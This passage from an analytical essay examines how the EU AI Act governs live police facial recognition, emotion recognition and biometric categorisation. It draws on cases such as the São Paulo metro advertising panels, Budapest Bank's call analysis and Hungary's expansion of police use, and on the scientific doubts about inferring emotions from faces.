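The argument for allowing some live searches is strongest when someone's life is at risk. If a kidnapper takes a child through a station, recordings may show the next day where they went, but by then it could be too late. *Fundamental rights implications of using live facial recognition*, published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) in 2019, gives finding missing children as an example of how the technology can protect people more quickly, but also stresses the weak position of those whose faces the police check against a watchlist.

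A total ban would prevent such a search even if a judge considered it necessary and every other method had failed. Requiring approval in each case partly answers the objection that police will use the technology routinely, but it does less to address the risk created by the equipment itself. Police can search a station within minutes only if suitable cameras and software are already installed there, and a later government can then easily extend the list of permitted uses. That risk is a good reason to put the list in EU law, where one government cannot extend it alone.

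The first two exceptions are easier to defend than the third, because finding a suspect is often less urgent than saving a victim. An armed robber on the run may still be dangerous, but some of the sixteen types of crime, such as environmental crime, rarely require an arrest within minutes. The annual reports could eventually show how often live searches find anyone, if governments supply useful figures.

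### National practice since the ban

Some governments are already expanding police use of facial recognition. McConvey (2026) reported on 1 October in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* that Italy had started using the technology live, as activity grew across Europe.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament extended police use of facial recognition to minor offences, including attendance at a banned Pride march. Attending a march is not on the Act's list of crimes, so police could not lawfully use live facial recognition to search for participants. It is less certain whether they could use recordings under Article 26(10), which requires a link to a criminal offence or threat, because lawyers can dispute whether a minor infringement qualifies. The boundary between live and recorded use is therefore important, but the Act does not define it in minutes. It treats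 "limited short delays" as real-time so that police cannot evade the ban by waiting briefly.

FRA's *Remote biometric identification for law enforcement purposes* describes a project that began in January 2023 and combined desk research with fieldwork on selected police uses to give police forces practical guidance. According to Interempresas' *La Agencia Europea de los Derechos Fundamentales reclama más controles*, published in October 2026, the resulting report covers seven countries and calls for controls before police start using remote biometric identification systems. The report raises questions about accuracy, the conditions of use and the consequences of a wrong identification.

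González Fuster's desk research lacked fieldwork. FRA's call for controls before use supports her general demand for safeguards, but it does not settle whether recordings need the same rules as live cameras.

FRA's *The Law Enforcement Directive* (2026) examined data protection in policing in all member states. It found problems with how well authorities understand and follow the rules, the resources of data protection officers, and the effectiveness of supervision. Police searches of recordings depend largely on this data protection system until December 2027. Even after that, a judge who approves a search will seldom be able to check what the police do with the results.

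## Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined two kinds of system that use biometric data for purposes other than identifying people. Emotion recognition systems use it to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions. Biometric categorisation systems use it to assign people to categories, such as sex, age, hair colour, tattoos, ethnic origin or sexual or political orientation.

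Both definitions relied on the term "biometric data", which the proposal, like the GDPR, limited to data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. This condition is odd because such systems do not need to identify people. A program that estimates age from wrinkles, for example, may use measurements too coarse to identify anyone. On a literal reading, it would not have counted as a categorisation system, so the proposal's rules for those systems would not have applied to it.

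The condition concerned what the data made possible, regardless of purpose, so a system that analysed detailed facial images could still have met it. But a regulator would have had to examine the software's internal data to check. JD Supra reports that the separate Parliament study that suggested the category "biometrics-based data" recommended detaching both definitions from the GDPR's concept of biometric data.

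### The São Paulo metro panels

González Fuster's 2020 study mentions a lawsuit that the Brazilian consumer institute IDEC brought over devices in a public metro that read the emotion, gender and age of passers-by. The devices were advertising screens with cameras, which the operator ViaQuatro had put on platform doors in the São Paulo metro in 2018. ViaQuatro argued that the system only detected faces and compiled statistics, without recognising anyone, but a court ordered it to pay damages in 2021.

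In 2020 González Fuster listed the case among disputes over facial recognition, although the panels could work without recognising anyone's face. The 2021 study treats identification and categorisation as separate problems, which fits the case better.

A European metro operator that installed the same screens under the Commission's proposed rules could have argued that the screens fell outside both definitions because its data were too coarse to identify passengers. Even if it had lost that argument, its main new duty would have been to inform passengers, because the proposal made emotion recognition high-risk only when police, border or migration authorities used it.

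The adopted Act closes the first loophole with its wider definition of biometric data. It also treats the screens as high-risk because they read emotions, but it does not ban them. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list "intelligent billboards" that adapt advertising to customers' emotions as permitted, unless they manipulate people in ways that another ban covers.

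### What the 2021 study proposed

González Fuster and Nadolna Peeters write of "so-called" emotion recognition in the abstract that LSTS reproduces, but do not use the qualifier for remote identification or categorisation. They do not explain the qualifier there, but the most likely reason is that "recognition" implies that the software detects a real emotion, which many scientists dispute.

On categorisation, they wanted to ban AI systems that use biometric data to assign people to categories that are themselves sensitive data, according to Digital Policy Alert (whose summary misprints "biometric" as "bi-directional"). The Commission had proposed no such ban. Under its proposal, a company that sorted people by their presumed sexual orientation, for example, would have faced mainly a duty to inform them, in addition to data protection law.

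Their option has the advantage of using the GDPR's established list, but that list omits sex, age and emotion, so the ban would not have stopped the São Paulo panels. Digital Policy Alert's summary doesn't mention a ban on emotion recognition either.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' use of data, wanted to go further. In a joint opinion of June 2021, they called for a ban on categorising people by ethnicity, gender or any other ground on which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination, including age and disability. They also called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reports, and would have allowed it only in certain cases, such as health or research.

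### Can software read emotions from a face?

Recital 44 of the Act expresses "serious concerns" about the scientific basis of emotion recognition and lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as shortcomings. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists used similar criteria to review research on facial movements in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). The European Commission cites the review in its guidelines.

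Scowling is a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowl, and a specific one if people who are not angry seldom do. It generalises if both hold across cultures and situations. Barrett and her colleagues found that people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary widely, even between people in the same situation. People also scowl for other reasons, such as when they concentrate.

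In an example with invented figures, a camera films 1,000 passengers, 50 of whom are angry. Of the angry passengers, 30% scowl, as do 5% of the others. Software that detects every scowl without error would flag 15 angry passengers and about 48 who are not angry, so about three out of four alerts would be wrong. A better camera would not help, because the error comes from inferring anger from a scowl.

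Developers can add other signals, such as voice or pulse, and may get better results in a narrow setting where they know what people are doing. Better results would weaken the scientific objection but strengthen the objection to the intrusion, because an employer who can tell which workers resent him has more power over them than one with an unreliable system.

### Emotions at work and at school

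Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers both sellers and users of these systems. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to *Prohibited AI*, a guide by the law firm Orrick.

Whether emotion recognition is legal depends largely on whose emotions the software reads. The European Commission explains in its non-binding guidelines that a call centre may not track its employees' anger but may track its customers'. It interprets the workplace broadly, to include job interviews and probation. A school may not measure pupils' attention by reading their emotions, though it may track their eye movements during an online exam to detect cheating. A language app that reads emotions is legal for someone learning at home, but not if a school requires pupils to use it.

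The exceptions are narrow. The Commission limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices and does not accept detecting burnout or depression at work as a medical reason. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't count. An employer may monitor stress in someone who operates dangerous machinery, but may not use the results to judge that person's performance.

Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so a system that warns a tired driver is legal. Observing that someone is smiling is not emotion recognition either, unless the system concludes that the person is happy. The Commission gives the example of a broadcaster that counts its presenters' smiles. On this reading, a supermarket could apparently count its cashiers' smiles and leave a manager to decide who seems unhappy, which comes close to defeating the purpose of the ban.

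It is also unclear whether the ban in Article 5(1)(f) covers intentions. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes them, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore considers it unclear whether an employer may use software to predict from video calls who is about to resign. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority interpret the ban as covering intentions. EPIC (2024), an American privacy group, responded to the Dutch authority's October 2024 request for views on its interpretation. The broader interpretation makes more sense, since an employee's plan to leave is at least as private as her mood.

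### Which traits the categorisation ban covers

Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to deduce their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. This is close to what González Fuster and Nadolna Peeters proposed, but the list is shorter than the GDPR's list of sensitive data. It omits health, and with it most information about disability. It also includes race but not ethnic origin, although a court may well treat the two together. Neither list includes sex or age.

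Some systems escape the ban because of the way they sort people. The European Commission considers it illegal to infer race from a voice, but not to sort people by skin colour. Clothes and accessories are not biometric data, so a camera that picks out women in headscarves is not a biometric categorisation system, even if its operator wants to find Muslims. The GDPR's rules on religious data may still apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's companion post on categorisation, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, raises the general problem of systems that don't explicitly infer a sensitive trait but have similar results to those that do.

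The definition also excludes categorisation that is a strictly necessary part of another commercial service. A shopping site can therefore analyse a customer's face to show how glasses would look on them. A platform that infers users' political views from their photographs to send them targeted messages cannot rely on this exclusion.

Another exception allows people to label or filter lawfully acquired biometric datasets. Developers may need to label faces by ethnic group to check that their training data represent everyone, since software trained on few faces from one group often makes more mistakes with that group. Police may sort seized images of child abuse by the victims' age and sex, or by marks on an abuser's hands.

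The exception ends with the words "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", which, read alone, could exempt the police from the ban altogether. The Commission's guidelines tie the exception to datasets that the police acquired lawfully, and recital 30 gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour. These sources would hardly justify a street camera that labels passers-by according to religion, but only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

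### Shops, police and borders

Outside workplaces and education, emotion recognition is high-risk but legal. Whether biometric categorisation is high-risk depends on the trait. Annex III of the Act refers to "sensitive or protected" attributes, which could include sex and age because EU equality law protects them. But recital 54 refers to traits protected under Article 9 of the GDPR, which would exclude sex and age. The European Commission follows the recital in its guidelines.

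Article 50(3) also requires anyone who uses an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system to inform the people exposed to it. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, while the high-risk duties are not yet in force. William Fry, an Irish law firm, notes that the duty applies whether or not the system is high-risk. *EU AI Act update*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, gives as examples a wearable device that infers mood and a system that groups visitors by age.

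The duty does not apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes, subject to safeguards. In the 2021 proposal this exemption covered only categorisation, and the legislators extended it to emotion recognition. The adopted Act therefore protects people less on this point than the proposal that González Fuster and Nadolna Peeters criticised.

| Use outside the bans | High-risk? | Must people be told? |
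|---|---|---|
| A shop reads customers' emotions | Yes | Yes |
| A shop estimates customers' sex or age | Unclear | Yes |
| A company infers disability from people's gait | Yes | Yes |
| Police read a suspect's emotions | Yes | No, if the law permits it for fighting crime |
| Border guards read travellers' emotions | Yes | Yes, unless the same exemption applies |

The Commission allows a supermarket to use cameras to judge from customers' emotions whether someone is about to commit a robbery, provided the shop does not track its employees and has sufficient safeguards. A notice at the door will probably satisfy Article 50(3), but it does little to help a customer whom the software wrongly flags as a robber.

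The high-risk duties will add protection, though less when shops use these systems than when public bodies do. Article 27 requires public bodies and private providers of public services, among others, to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that these assessments begin on 2 December 2027. A metro operator would probably have to do one, but an ordinary supermarket would not.

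### A wider ban or regulated use

The Parliament's position of June 2023 would have extended the ban on emotion recognition to policing and border control. It would also have banned categorisation by any sensitive or protected trait, with an exception for therapy. Digital rights groups, including EDRi, had asked for a general ban on emotion recognition the year before.

The Tony Blair Institute accepts that a blanket ban on emotion recognition might help protect fundamental rights, but expects it would also curtail innovation that benefits individuals and society. It recommends governing the technology instead. This argument is convincing for software that helps autistic people interpret others' emotions. But the exception for health that the data protection authorities suggested in 2021 could permit such software without justifying the use of emotion recognition on shoppers.

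The technology industry association CCIA also makes a legal argument. Its *Biometrics AI Explained* (2023) notes that biometrics are part of everyday products such as voice assistants and that the GDPR already sets strict requirements for biometric data. This is a fair answer to proposals about identification, but a much weaker one to proposals about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, because the strictest of those requirements apply only to data used for identification.

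A Hungarian case partly supports each side. Budapest Bank used AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees in recorded phone calls. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that this broke the GDPR and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. So the existing law was enough to end the practice. But the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, without the special protection of Article 9, and acted only after the bank had analysed the calls.

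The case for a wider ban on emotion recognition is strongest for police and border guards. The EU itself funded iBorderCtrl, a project that ended in 2019, in which researchers tested software that looked for signs of lying in travellers' facial movements. Legislators justified the ban in workplaces and schools by the weak science and the imbalance of power. Both reasons apply at least as much to a traveller at a border, who can't refuse the interview and may not get into the country if the software is wrong.
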